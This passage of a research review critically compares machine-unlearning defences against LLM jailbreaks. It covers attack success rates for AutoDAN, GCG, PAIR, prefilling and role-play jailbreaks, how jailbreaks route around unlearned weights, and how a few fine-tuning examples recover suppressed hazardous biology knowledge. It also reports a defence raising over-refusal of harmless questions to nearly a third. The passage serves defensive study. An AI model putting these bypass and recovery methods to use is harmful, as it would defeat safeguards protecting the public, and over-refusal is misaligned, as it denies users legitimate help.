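Here $P_\theta(y_h\mid x)$ is the probability of harmful answer $y_h$ under the model in training, $P_0$ is the same probability under the original model, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The quantity $r$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. The gradient of this loss term with respect to that log-probability has size $\beta\,\sigma(\beta r)$. With $\beta=1$, the gradient is about fifty times smaller once the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start. With a smaller $\beta$, it shrinks more slowly as the answer becomes less likely. The full loss also has terms for refusals and for harmless answers.

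The same setting makes it hard to separate unlearning from ordinary safety training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, in this case a refusal over a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1, the perplexity of harmful answers to the training questions was 2.71 with a large $\beta$ and about 1.4 million with a small one. They therefore count DPO as unlearning when $\beta$ is small enough, whereas Li and colleagues use DPO as an example of the conventional defences that SafeLLM improves on.

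*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) points out that training on whole answers puts the same pressure on punctuation and articles as on the words that carry the knowledge, and can damage important words unrelated to the target. SafeLLM's token-level approach tries to avoid this. *Unlearning What Matters* proposes finding the tokens whose predictions depend most on the targeted knowledge and training only on those. This makes sense for precision, but some of the extra training may be useful for defence. Whole-answer training covers every step of a harmful procedure and the phrases that introduce it, so an attacker who gets past one suppressed word still meets others.

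### Disrupting internal states

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) does not target answers at all. It trains the model so that harmful text produces a meaningless hidden state partway through the layers. The loss, as Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write it, is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta(x_F)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta(x_R)-h_0(x_R)\|^2.$$

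$h_\theta$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and $h_0$ is the hidden state at the same layer of the original model. $x_F$ and $x_R$ are texts from the forget set and the retain set, $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. Training moves the hidden states for harmful text towards $cu$ while keeping those for harmless text where they were.

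If the training succeeds completely, every token of a harmful text has nearly the same vector at the chosen layer, so the later layers receive almost no information about what the text says. Dang and colleagues show that, under this assumption, next-token scores become random and the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, they found that the highest token scores did drop for biology and cybersecurity questions.

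They use the same assumption to explain why RMU resists automatically optimised suffixes. The attack that finds these suffixes calculates which token change would do most to bring out the harmful answer. If the hidden state no longer depends on the tokens, the calculated effects are close to zero and the attacker can't tell which changes help. This obstructs one search method but doesn't show that no working suffix exists. An attacker using trial and error doesn't need the calculation. The assumption also covers only texts that the model steers to $cu$, so someone designing a new attack would look for a prompt that avoids the steering.

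Circuit breakers work in a similar way with a looser target. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the loss on a harmful answer is

$$L_h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(y_h),\,h_\theta(y_h))\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss disappears once the new state is at right angles to the old one, and any such direction will do. A second term keeps the states for harmless text close to the original. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) found this loss more stable than RMU's, which failed to converge when the target was a random vector of length one. Dang and colleagues' work suggests a reason, because they found that RMU's training fails when the hidden states are longer than the target vector. Their own variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of the states and so works at most layers.

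To disrupt harmful text and leave harmless text alone, the model has to tell them apart, and in this respect both methods resemble refusal training more than deletion. RMU leaves the layers above the chosen one unchanged, so they keep whatever they had learned. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports that the model's internal states show when a circuit breaker has activated. Both methods improve on refusal training because the model has to recognise a harmful answer rather than a harmful prompt. An attacker can disguise the prompt freely but has less control over the answer, and the disruption can begin partway through an answer.

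### Choosing which weights to change

Two other defences train only selected weights, and they select them in opposite ways. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (CKU) protects the weights that hold useful knowledge. It scores each feed-forward weight by its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss, $|W\odot\nabla_WL(x)|$, averaged over ordinary instructions. Changing a high-scoring weight would hurt ordinary performance, so CKU freezes the top 80% and trains the rest to make harmful answers less likely, with a cap like Eraser's.

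This avoids having to find harmful knowledge, but it assumes that harmful and useful knowledge mostly use different weights. Where they share weights, the freeze preserves both kinds of knowledge. The researchers chose the 80% figure by testing several proportions and comparing how well the resulting models resisted a simplified version of the optimised-suffix attack. CKU is therefore partly tuned to that attack, so good results against it would not be evidence that CKU protects against unseen attacks.

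In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe Layer-AdvPatcher, a method that starts by finding the model's most toxic layer. They define this as the layer that, if it were the last, would give the highest total probability to agreeable openings such as "sure" and "absolutely" in response to harmful prompts. They then train that layer to be more toxic, randomly drop about a tenth of the tokens from harmful prompts, and collect the varied harmful answers that result. These answers are the forget set for the original model. The unlearning loss lowers their probability, raises the probability of harmless responses to the same prompts, and limits drift on ordinary text.

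Of these methods, generating new harmful examples comes closest to anticipating attacks, but it produces only variations on prompts the developers already had. The choice of layers is also odd, because Ouyang and colleagues edit layers 30 and 31 of Llama 2, while the score rises sharply at layers 21 to 24.

### Does finding knowledge show where to edit?

SafeLLM and Layer-AdvPatcher are both based on the assumption that one should edit a model where the harmful knowledge or behaviour is located. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several other methods that take this approach, including one that tests which components look up a fact and fine-tunes those, and one that finds and disrupts vectors for particular concepts in the feed-forward layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Does Localization Inform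 Editing?* and found that it was wrong for the facts and methods they studied.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a model. In one example, a model completing a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original hidden states at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

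Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues also used. For each fact, they edited various layers with ROME, a method from the same family as SafeLLM's update, and measured how well each edit worked. At layer 6, the method's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

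Some layers are better to edit than others, but the same layers are better for nearly every fact, so tracing an individual fact adds almost nothing. Across all the variants and editing methods tested, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success. Erasing facts instead of replacing them made little difference. Locating facts by setting internal representations to zero, which is close to how SafeLLM picks a layer, gave the same result. On this evidence, SafeLLM might do as well with a fixed layer and no search.

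Li and colleagues' own measurements also give no single location. In one analysis of GPT-J, the strongest pushes towards harmful words are in layers 5 to 8, but in another the largest overall contribution is in layers 1 and 2.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Controlled experiments described in *SoK* are consistent with this, since changes to randomly chosen regions produced unlearning as good as changes to regions selected by localisation. Overriding a fact suits a developer who only wants different outputs, but it may not protect against unseen attacks, because the original fact stays in place and another prompt might reach it without triggering the override.

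These results concern short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues say that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. The results are also all hard to interpret because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores anything. If localisation fails, location may be unimportant, or the tracing method may have identified the wrong place.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They trained open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They split these people into six groups, and training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used several unlearning methods to remove the details of three groups, and checked whether the methods changed the weights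 assigned to those groups. They measured the probability that a weight from the true location shows more sign of targeted change than a weight from elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. SimNPO is a relative of Safe Unlearning, and it suppressed the addresses very well while changing weights almost indiscriminately. Boglioni and colleagues gave another method the true location, and it scored 0.915. That method used a very simple loss, forgot the addresses well, and resisted attempts to recover them better than the others did, though SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers.

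This fits the earlier findings better than it first appears to. Edits in many parts of a model can change its output, so an edit's location is a poor guide to whether it will seem to work. Location may still determine whether the knowledge is gone afterwards, which Hase and colleagues did not test.

*LACUNA* also tests AlphaEdit, a close relative of SafeLLM's update that is designed to leave protected knowledge completely unchanged. It produced the least forgetting of the methods tested. Boglioni and colleagues found that it couldn't separate records with a similar structure, and that stronger settings damaged the details it should keep almost as much as those it should remove. The two-slot example has the same problem when harmful and harmless keys overlap.

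*LACUNA* is a difficult test for existing methods because the knowledge to be removed is in single weights scattered at random, and a method that edits a whole matrix can't match that pattern. The good result also depends on a map of where the knowledge is stored, which developers of ordinary models don't have. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in such models may not be very localised. If knowledge of how to make a weapon is spread over weights that are also used for ordinary chemistry, even a perfect map would not show which weights a developer could safely erase.

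## Experiments with new questions and standard jailbreaks

The simplest way to test an unlearning defence is to ask the defended model harmful questions that are not in its forget set, using jailbreaks that other researchers have published. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report that unlearning does very well on such tests. But in a later comparison, *JPU*, two of the same defences did barely better than no defence on one model. The results differ partly because the groups designed their tests differently.

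### A hundred questions for training and a hundred for testing

Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench's 200 standard ones and tested on the other 100. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer, and the researchers checked all the texts by hand. The training data also included a retain set of 1,000 ordinary conversations, but no jailbreak prompts.

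They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, both small models from 2024, and then attacked them in six ways. In the mildest attack, they simply asked the question. They also tried ten hand-written jailbreaks, including role-play and requests to switch on an unrestricted mode. Three automated attacks adjust the prompt to the target model: AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each reply. In the sixth attack, prefilling, the attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the 100 unseen questions.

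| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama, refusal training | Llama, Safe Unlearning | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 25 | 17 | 0 | 67 | 34 | 1 |
| Hand-written | 67.8 | 54.3 | 0.8 | 74.2 | 27.3 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN | 91 | 78 | 1 | 94 | 77 | 4 |
| GCG | 73 | 68 | 4 | 87 | 84 | 5 |
| PAIR | 80 | 69 | 15 | 73 | 65 | 26 |
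| Prefilling | 87 | 88 | 0 | 92 | 85 | 0 |

The models without a defence are somewhat weaker than the released ones because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on the ordinary conversations to make the comparison fair. They acknowledge that such training can erode a model's existing safety. This probably exaggerates how much Safe Unlearning improves on no defence, but it doesn't explain the gap between Safe Unlearning and refusal training, since both used the same conversations.

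Refusal training helped Mistral against hand-written jailbreaks but did little against the automated attacks, and on Llama it didn't help against prefilling at all. Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of every attack except PAIR to 5% or less. It worked nearly as well on new questions as on the training questions. Hand-written jailbreaks against Llama, for instance, succeeded 0.1% of the time on the training questions and 0.8% on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues call this spread to new questions the ripple effect.

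They repeated a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen2.5, another family of open models from 2024, with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. After Safe Unlearning, GCG succeeded on 4%, 5% and 1% of the unseen questions, against 62% to 64% after refusal training. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. This is evidence that the effect isn't limited to one small model, though the Qwen experiments left out PAIR, the attack that had worked best on the other two models.

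Two other automated attacks, GPTFuzzer and DRA, gave similar results. On Llama, GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 39% without a defence to 1%, and DRA's fell from 75% to 7%. DRA still succeeded 14% of the time on Mistral. All of this protection is proactive, though Zhang and colleagues knew about the attacks when they designed the experiment.

### Lost knowledge or a kind of answer the model avoids

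The refusals in Safe Unlearning's training data can't explain much of this, because refusal training used the same ones and failed. When Zhang and colleagues removed the refusal term from Safe Unlearning, both models answered harmful questions with meaningless, repetitive text, such as the word "user" over and over. So the term that lowers the probability of harmful answers seems to be the main reason the models don't give them, while the refusal term teaches the models to give a sensible reply instead. The researchers don't report attack success for this version, so we can't tell whether it would resist jailbreaks as well as the full method.

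It is harder to tell whether the blocking comes from lost knowledge. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to harmful answers clustering inside the model and sharing steps and phrases. Only the shared steps are knowledge in the ordinary sense. For example, answers about several different crimes involve a false identity document, so unlearning that step in one answer could remove part of another. But steps specific to an unseen request also became very improbable, even though no training answer had contained them.

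The breadth of the ripple effect is useful to a defender, but it is also a reason to doubt that the model has forgotten anything. A hundred answers about some crimes don't contain the facts needed for a hundred other answers about different crimes, and nothing in the training targets those facts for deletion. It seems more likely that the model learned to avoid a general type of answer.

Zhang and colleagues' examples of individual tokens fit this reading. In an answer to an unseen question about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.510 to 4 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 12,000. In an answer to another unseen question, the probability of a stock opening ("Here are some ways") fell from 0.230 to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, a factor of about 14 billion. The corresponding opening in an answer about Japanese business etiquette stayed at 0.93. In these few hand-picked cases, the training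 suppressed the stock phrasing of a harmful answer far more than its content, and did so only where the answer was harmful.

Prefilling supplies the opening of a harmful answer and still failed every time, so the model must be able to abandon a harmful answer partway through as well as avoid starting one. This requires it to respond to what it is writing, which it can do whether or not it still has the knowledge to finish the answer.

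Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows how little forgetting, as researchers usually measure it, a defence may need. They trained Llama with the large-$\beta$ version of DPO, the preference-training method. The perplexity of harmful answers to unseen questions only rose from 1.71 to 2.2, yet hand-written jailbreaks fell from 67.8% to 24.1% and prefilling from 87% to 12%. The small change in perplexity is deceptive because perplexity averages over every token. For a harmful answer of 300 tokens, a length chosen for illustration, the total change in log-probability is

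$$300\times(\ln 2.2-\ln 1.71)\approx 76,$$

which makes the whole answer about $10^{33}$ times less probable. Three tokens that each became $10^{11}$ times less probable would account for that, with the other 297 unchanged. A model in that condition would block a lot of attacks and still know practically everything in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that thorough unlearning is essential, because the methods that raised the perplexity of harmful answers most tended to block most attacks. The tendency has exceptions. On Mistral, harmful answers had a perplexity of about 4,600 after RMU (which scrambles the model's internal states) and 40 after the large-$\beta$ DPO, but hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 14.6% of the time against RMU and 7.7% against DPO. Li and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. After DPO, their Vicuna model had much higher perplexity on the harmful answers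 from one question set than on those from another (870,000 against 270), but jailbreaks succeeded more often on the first set (21.9% against 11.7%).

### Where the ripple effect stops

PAIR succeeded on 15% of the unseen questions with Llama and 26% with Mistral, well above the rate of under 10% in Zhang and colleagues' abstract. The attack itself mattered more than the new questions, since PAIR also succeeded on 14% of the questions Safe Unlearning had trained on with Llama and 17% with Mistral. Training Llama to unlearn a harmful answer to the exact question gave it almost no extra protection against PAIR.

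Many of the failures under PAIR were requests for persuasive writing, such as a post presenting disabled people as an economic burden, though Zhang and colleagues don't report what share were of this type. The argument for removal had trouble with this kind of dispersed harm, and the PAIR results show that the problem occurs in practice.

Zhang and colleagues found the failures on implicit and context-dependent harm by running GCG against the Llama model after Safe Unlearning, using 15 questions from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024. Most failures in the categories for discrimination, hate and harm to children involved implicit harm, while failures in those for privacy, sexual content, violence and operational misuse often depended on context or policy. The abstract of the conference version calls this the "generalization boundary" of the ripple effect. The pattern is what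 one would expect if Safe Unlearning teaches a model to avoid answers that look harmful, because a harmful answer that looks ordinary would fall outside the cluster.

The model can also make the opposite error and refuse a harmless question because it looks harmful. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Safe Unlearning raised the share that Llama refused from 4.0% to 29.6%, and the share that Mistral refused from 2.8% to 7.2%. Refusing almost a third of such questions would annoy a lot of legitimate users. Llama with circuit breakers blocked attacks about as well but refused only 5.2% of the questions, so that level of protection doesn't require so many refusals. Zhang and colleagues think a developer could largely fix the problem by adding questions of this type to the training.

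The two models still answered 97% and 99% of related harmless questions, but this result calls for some caution because GPT-4o wrote the questions by following broad, easy examples, such as what people use a VPN for. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) generated test cases meant to find damage, both close to the unlearned material and further away. Unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of these cases, though the original model could answer them. That figure is a worst case from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't contradict the 97%. Together, the two results mostly show that the amount of damage a test finds depends heavily on who picks the questions.

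A more systematic approach is to measure the damage to knowledge at increasing distances from the unlearned topic. *RippleBench* (2025) does this for eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, using about 353,000 biology questions that spread out from 584 topics. These measurements would help to distinguish removal from avoidance. Removing particular facts should damage closely related knowledge but not distant knowledge, while learned avoidance might leave even closely related knowledge intact if the question sounds innocent.

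### SafeLLM against its competitors

SafeLLM claims more than Safe Unlearning does, and Li and colleagues tested it on older models, GPT-J-6B (2021), Vicuna-7B (2023) and Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023). For training, they used the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions. For testing, they combined 350 harmful questions from two other collections, StrongREJECT and GPTFuzzer, with their fifteen adversarial prompts.

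Some of the test questions were less new than others, because Li and colleagues made them by rewording 100 harmful themes from AdvBench, the training set. They note that test questions "often share semantic structures and lexical patterns with training samples", which in effect means the test was easy, and they don't report separate results for questions without this resemblance.

The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded for SafeLLM and three other unlearning defences.

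| Model and questions | No defence | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, StrongREJECT | 79.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Vicuna, GPTFuzzer | 72.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, StrongREJECT | 84.1 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2, GPTFuzzer | 78.3 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-J, StrongREJECT | 90.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-J, GPTFuzzer | 76.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

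SafeLLM has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) outright in three of the six rows and ties with Safe Unlearning in one, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that it "consistently achieves the lowest ASR across all model-attack combinations". CKU has a lower rate on Vicuna with the GPTFuzzer questions, and Safe Unlearning's rate is a full point lower on Llama 2 with StrongREJECT. Li and colleagues also report a second round of scores, apparently from reworded questions. Over both rounds, SafeLLM is lowest outright in seven of twelve comparisons, and its biggest lead is 1.1 points.

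These leads are smaller than an inconsistency in the paper's own results. Li and colleagues report the same helpfulness scores for Vicuna (69.2 and 77.3) in their main results on the training questions and in their comparison of limits on the size of an edit, at the setting they favour. But SafeLLM's attack success rate is 2.2% in one place and 4.2% in the other. In another comparison, the rate is 6.3% in the table and 5.9% in the text. The paper also doesn't name the judge that decided which answers counted as harmful. Given these problems, the results don't justify ranking the four defences.

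Li and colleagues do show that SafeLLM works much better than refusal training, which left jailbreaks succeeding 35% to 72% of the time on the test questions. SafeLLM also transferred to new questions better than DPO. On Vicuna, the jailbreak success rates on the training questions were close, at 6.2% for DPO and 4.2% for SafeLLM, but on StrongREJECT they rose to 21.9% for DPO and only 6.2% for SafeLLM.

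These results aren't evidence that SafeLLM's distinctive feature, tracing harm to single tokens, removes knowledge more completely than training on whole answers. If it did, we would hope to see SafeLLM clearly outperform Safe Unlearning and Eraser, but all the unlearning defences leave between 5% and 9% of the jailbreaks working. Li and colleagues call SafeLLM's rate "near zero", but one success in sixteen is a lot for a seriously dangerous subject, especially with only fifteen prompts to choose from.

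Li and colleagues didn't test their claim that the forgetting is irreversible. They support it with the second round of scores, in which they attacked the edited model again with the same categories of jailbreak. They didn't retrain the edited model to see whether the knowledge returned, or give it part of a harmful answer and ask for the rest, and they don't describe searching for new prompts to use against it.

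### The same defences in other hands

Developers usually report better results for their own defences than competitors do, so outside tests are valuable even when the tester is promoting a rival method. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tests the approach of unlearning a list of harmful examples. Attack success fell to nearly 0% on the listed types of question but remained substantially higher on jailbreaks. The paper also tests Eraser and SKU, a method that first amplifies a model's harmful behaviour and then subtracts the change from its weights. Both occasionally reduced jailbreak success to nearly 0% on a particular task and model, but overall the rates ranged from about 5% to several tens of per cent.

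*Exclusive Unlearning* concludes that this approach doesn't generalise well enough from listed examples, and proposes choosing a domain to keep and forgetting everything outside it. That would suit a medical assistant better than a general chatbot. The low end of the paper's range for Eraser agrees with the 7% to 9% that Li and colleagues measured. The high end suggests that their result depends on the models and prompts they used.

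*JPU* has the largest set of attacks. Its developers combined 1,481 jailbreak templates and suffixes from six published methods with 50 AdvBench questions. Filtering left about 70,000 prompts, which they call MIX-JAIL. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that succeeded against two models, one from 2023 and one from 2024.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
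| None | 21.15 | 16.43 |
| RSFT (refusal training on generated attacks) | 15.20 | 15.10 |
| Eraser | 14.76 | 15.90 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45 | 15.65 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.15 | 14.80 |
| CKU | 8.15 | 14.10 |
| JPU | 4.44 | 12.20 |

On Llama 3, Safe Unlearning reduced the number of successful attacks by about a twentieth. Eraser did slightly worse, and both did worse than RSFT, which isn't designed to remove knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where Safe Unlearning stopped almost all hand-written jailbreaks on the closely related Llama 3.1.

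Some of the difference comes from the starting point. Zhang and colleagues began with models whose safety they may have weakened, and with attacks that mostly worked. Most of the MIX-JAIL prompts already fail against an undefended Llama 3, so there are fewer easy successes to prevent. But this can't explain the whole difference, because GPTFuzzer's templates make up about a third of MIX-JAIL, and in Zhang and colleagues' test they almost stopped working after Safe Unlearning. Unless those templates hardly ever worked on Llama 3 before unlearning, the two groups must have trained rather different versions of Safe Unlearning.

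Judging by the refusal rates, the *JPU* version of Safe Unlearning may have been much gentler than Zhang and colleagues' version. It made Llama 3 refuse 5.44% of the XSTest questions, up from 3.20%, while Zhang and colleagues' version made Llama 3.1 refuse 29.6%. If so, much of the protection in the original experiment came with a tendency to refuse anything that sounded dangerous, and a developer who wants a model that refuses less often might have to give up some of that protection. Neither group tested both versions on the same model, which a direct comparison would require.

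### Jailbreaks that go round the unlearned weights

Before introducing its own defence, *JPU* investigates why unlearned models still fail. It scores the weights of a Llama 2 model defended with Eraser by their importance for jailbreaks that still work and for plain harmful questions. In the middle layers, the two sets of important weights overlap very little. *JPU* then traces how signals pass from layer to layer and finds that the routes taken by the jailbreaks gradually merge with the route for plain questions towards the last layers.

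So a jailbreak can produce the same harmful answer through weights that unlearning left unchanged. This supports the premise that different attacks lead to similar answers, but it also gives a reason why unlearning may not protect against new jailbreaks. Developers usually unlearn with plain questions, and this training can stop the model from giving a harmful answer to a plain question without removing the answer from the model or blocking other ways to get it.

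This analysis covers only one unlearning method, and the team infers the "erased" region from the weights that matter for plain questions, rather than from the weights that Eraser changed most. Hase and colleagues showed that the place where a method detects a fact can be a poor guide to what an edit there will do. The *JPU* team did test their choice of weights by training an equal number chosen at random, which left attack success on Llama 2 at 20.0%, barely below the undefended 21.15%. But JPU normally trains only about 0.05% of the weights, so a random choice would mostly miss any relevant ones.

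It's also debatable whether JPU unlearns anything. It traces routes back from the probability that the answer begins with "Sure", a word that signals agreement but contains no harmful knowledge. It then trains the selected weights to produce a refusal and to bring the internal state closer to that of a safe response. No term in its loss directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer. JPU's success is therefore not evidence that removing knowledge works, though it may be a better defence than the earlier ones, and on XSTest it made both models refuse less often than before.

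### Training on freshly mined attacks

JPU begins with about 200 jailbreak prompts. In each round, it finds the ones the current model fails to refuse, makes variations of them, and trains the model on the results. This is meant to help the defence keep up with a changing attacker. In experiments on Llama 2, about 21.5% of attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor of AutoDAN, still worked when JPU trained on a fixed collection of attacks, compared with 12.7% when it kept generating new ones.

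*JPU* states that unlearning with fixed data can't deal with adaptive jailbreaks, and its remedy is to train on more jailbreaks. Developers wouldn't need to look for attacks if erasing harmful knowledge stopped every attack that needs it. A defender of unlearning could answer that existing methods remove knowledge incompletely, and that complete removal would still work. That may be right, but the argument then depends on future methods.

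Mining attacks lets the model's developers simulate an attacker before release instead of waiting for real attacks, as Biggio and Roli's proactive designer does. Whether this protects against new attacks depends on how far the effect extends beyond the simulated families. MIX-JAIL is a poor test of that because five of its six attack methods also supplied material for JPU's training prompts. The sixth contributed only 24 of the 1,481 templates and suffixes, or 1.6%. The harmful questions come from the same list of 50.

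The published version of *JPU* says there is no overlap with the test data because the tests use complete jailbreak prompts, not bare questions. The *JPU* preprint, from a few months earlier, does not include this sentence. The team mention separating their data, so they may well have kept identical prompts out of the test. The test prompts would then be new, but most still belong to jailbreak families that JPU trained on and contain questions it may have trained on. The earlier defences did not have this advantage, so the comparison in the table is unfair to them.

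Two other results are more informative. In the first, JPU gave proactive protection against a new family of attack, which changes how the model samples its words and leaves the prompt alone. JPU's training prompts contain nothing like it, and the test questions come from a separate collection. JPU cut the attack's success rate from 19% to 1% on Llama 2 and from 17% to 4% on Llama 3, while the other defences left it at 6% to 10%. In the second, JPU did worse than two other defences. Against AutoDAN on one set of questions, it left 11.15% of attacks working on Llama 3, compared with 9.83% for CKU and 10.79% for Safe Unlearning.

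The other result comes from an experiment that varied the attack families JPU trained on. The chart's labels don't clearly match its bars, so the figures here follow the reading that fits the text. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against an undefended Llama 2 63.7% of the time. Training only on attacks disguised as programming tasks lowered this to 30.0%. Adding AutoDAN-Turbo's own family lowered it to 17.1%, and adding optimised suffixes lowered it to 12.7%. Training on the programming attacks alone lowered GPTFuzzer's success rate from 16.4% to 0.6%.

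So training on one family of jailbreaks also protected against others, and in one case the protection was complete enough to make further patching unnecessary. Against the more successful attack, it removed about half of the danger, and removing much of the rest required examples from that attack's own family. Some of the carry-over may come from the harmful questions, because JPU's training included refusing requests from the same list of 50 that the tests then presented in new jailbreaks.

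### Prepared prompts and attackers who search

These experiments show that lowering the probability of harmful answers protects a model better than teaching it to refuse harmful questions asked plainly, at least when the developers of the method do the training. The protection extends to many questions and jailbreak families that weren't used in the training. The experiments don't show how well a defence would work against an attack unknown to its developers. Zhang and colleagues released the first version of their paper in July 2024, and nearly every attack they used dates from 2023 or earlier in 2024. AutoDAN-Turbo appeared a few months later, so its use in MIX-JAIL could have tested Safe Unlearning against a later attack. However, it contributed only nine templates, and *JPU* doesn't report Safe Unlearning's score on them separately.

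How researchers use an attack matters as much as its date. Li and colleagues' score is the average success of a fixed set of prompts, which is weak evidence of how well the best prompt an attacker could find would work. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, using searches against each defended model. Their most successful search, PAIR, needed only text access.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* shows that how well unlearning appears to work can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. It reports multiple-choice biology results for a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with a method called OrthoGrad. The model got 27.42% of the questions right, close to guessing if each question has four options. Two text-only attacks each lowered its score to 24.74%. An enhanced version of GCG, which uses the model's weights, raised it to 62.45%.

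PAIR's success in the other experiment doesn't conflict with this. A harmful-text classifier will count a hateful essay, which takes no special knowledge to write, whereas a biology test counts only correct answers. The biology result is stronger evidence against the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. The unlearning would have looked complete if only text-only attacks had been tried, but an attacker with the weights could still recover most of the answers.

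## Experiments that try to recover the unlearned knowledge

Jailbreak tests measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and a model can stop giving them without forgetting anything. In a recovery test, researchers try to bring the unlearned knowledge back without teaching it again. If it comes back, it was still in the weights and the unlearning had only suppressed it. Since the recovery method undid the suppression, an attack nobody has seen yet might do so too. This last inference is the least certain, because many recovery methods change the model's weights, which someone who can only write prompts can't do.

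Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a precise meaning. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should look the same whichever year is correct, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal then requires

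$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the weights reveal about the answer. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from the model's other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate how much of the unlearned information remains in a real language model, so researchers try various methods of recovering it. One success shows that some information remains, but a failure may only mean that they tried the wrong method. If the method involves further training, they also have to rule out that the training itself supplied the answers.

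### Ten examples of ordinary biology

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran the main tests in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused to answer, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

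The study compared three defended versions of Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model. One used RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states on harmful text. Another used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of hazardous answers with much the same loss as Safe Unlearning. The third was a control, trained with DPO to refuse questions on the same topics without aiming to remove any knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered correctly. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

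| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling directions in the hidden states | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adapted prompt search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

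Training the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology and excludes the hazardous topics, restored 92% of the accuracy it had lost. Its general knowledge hardly changed. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered completely. Ten passages of harmless biology can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so the model must have retained those answers. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, which is even less likely to teach it anything, raised its score by 24 points.

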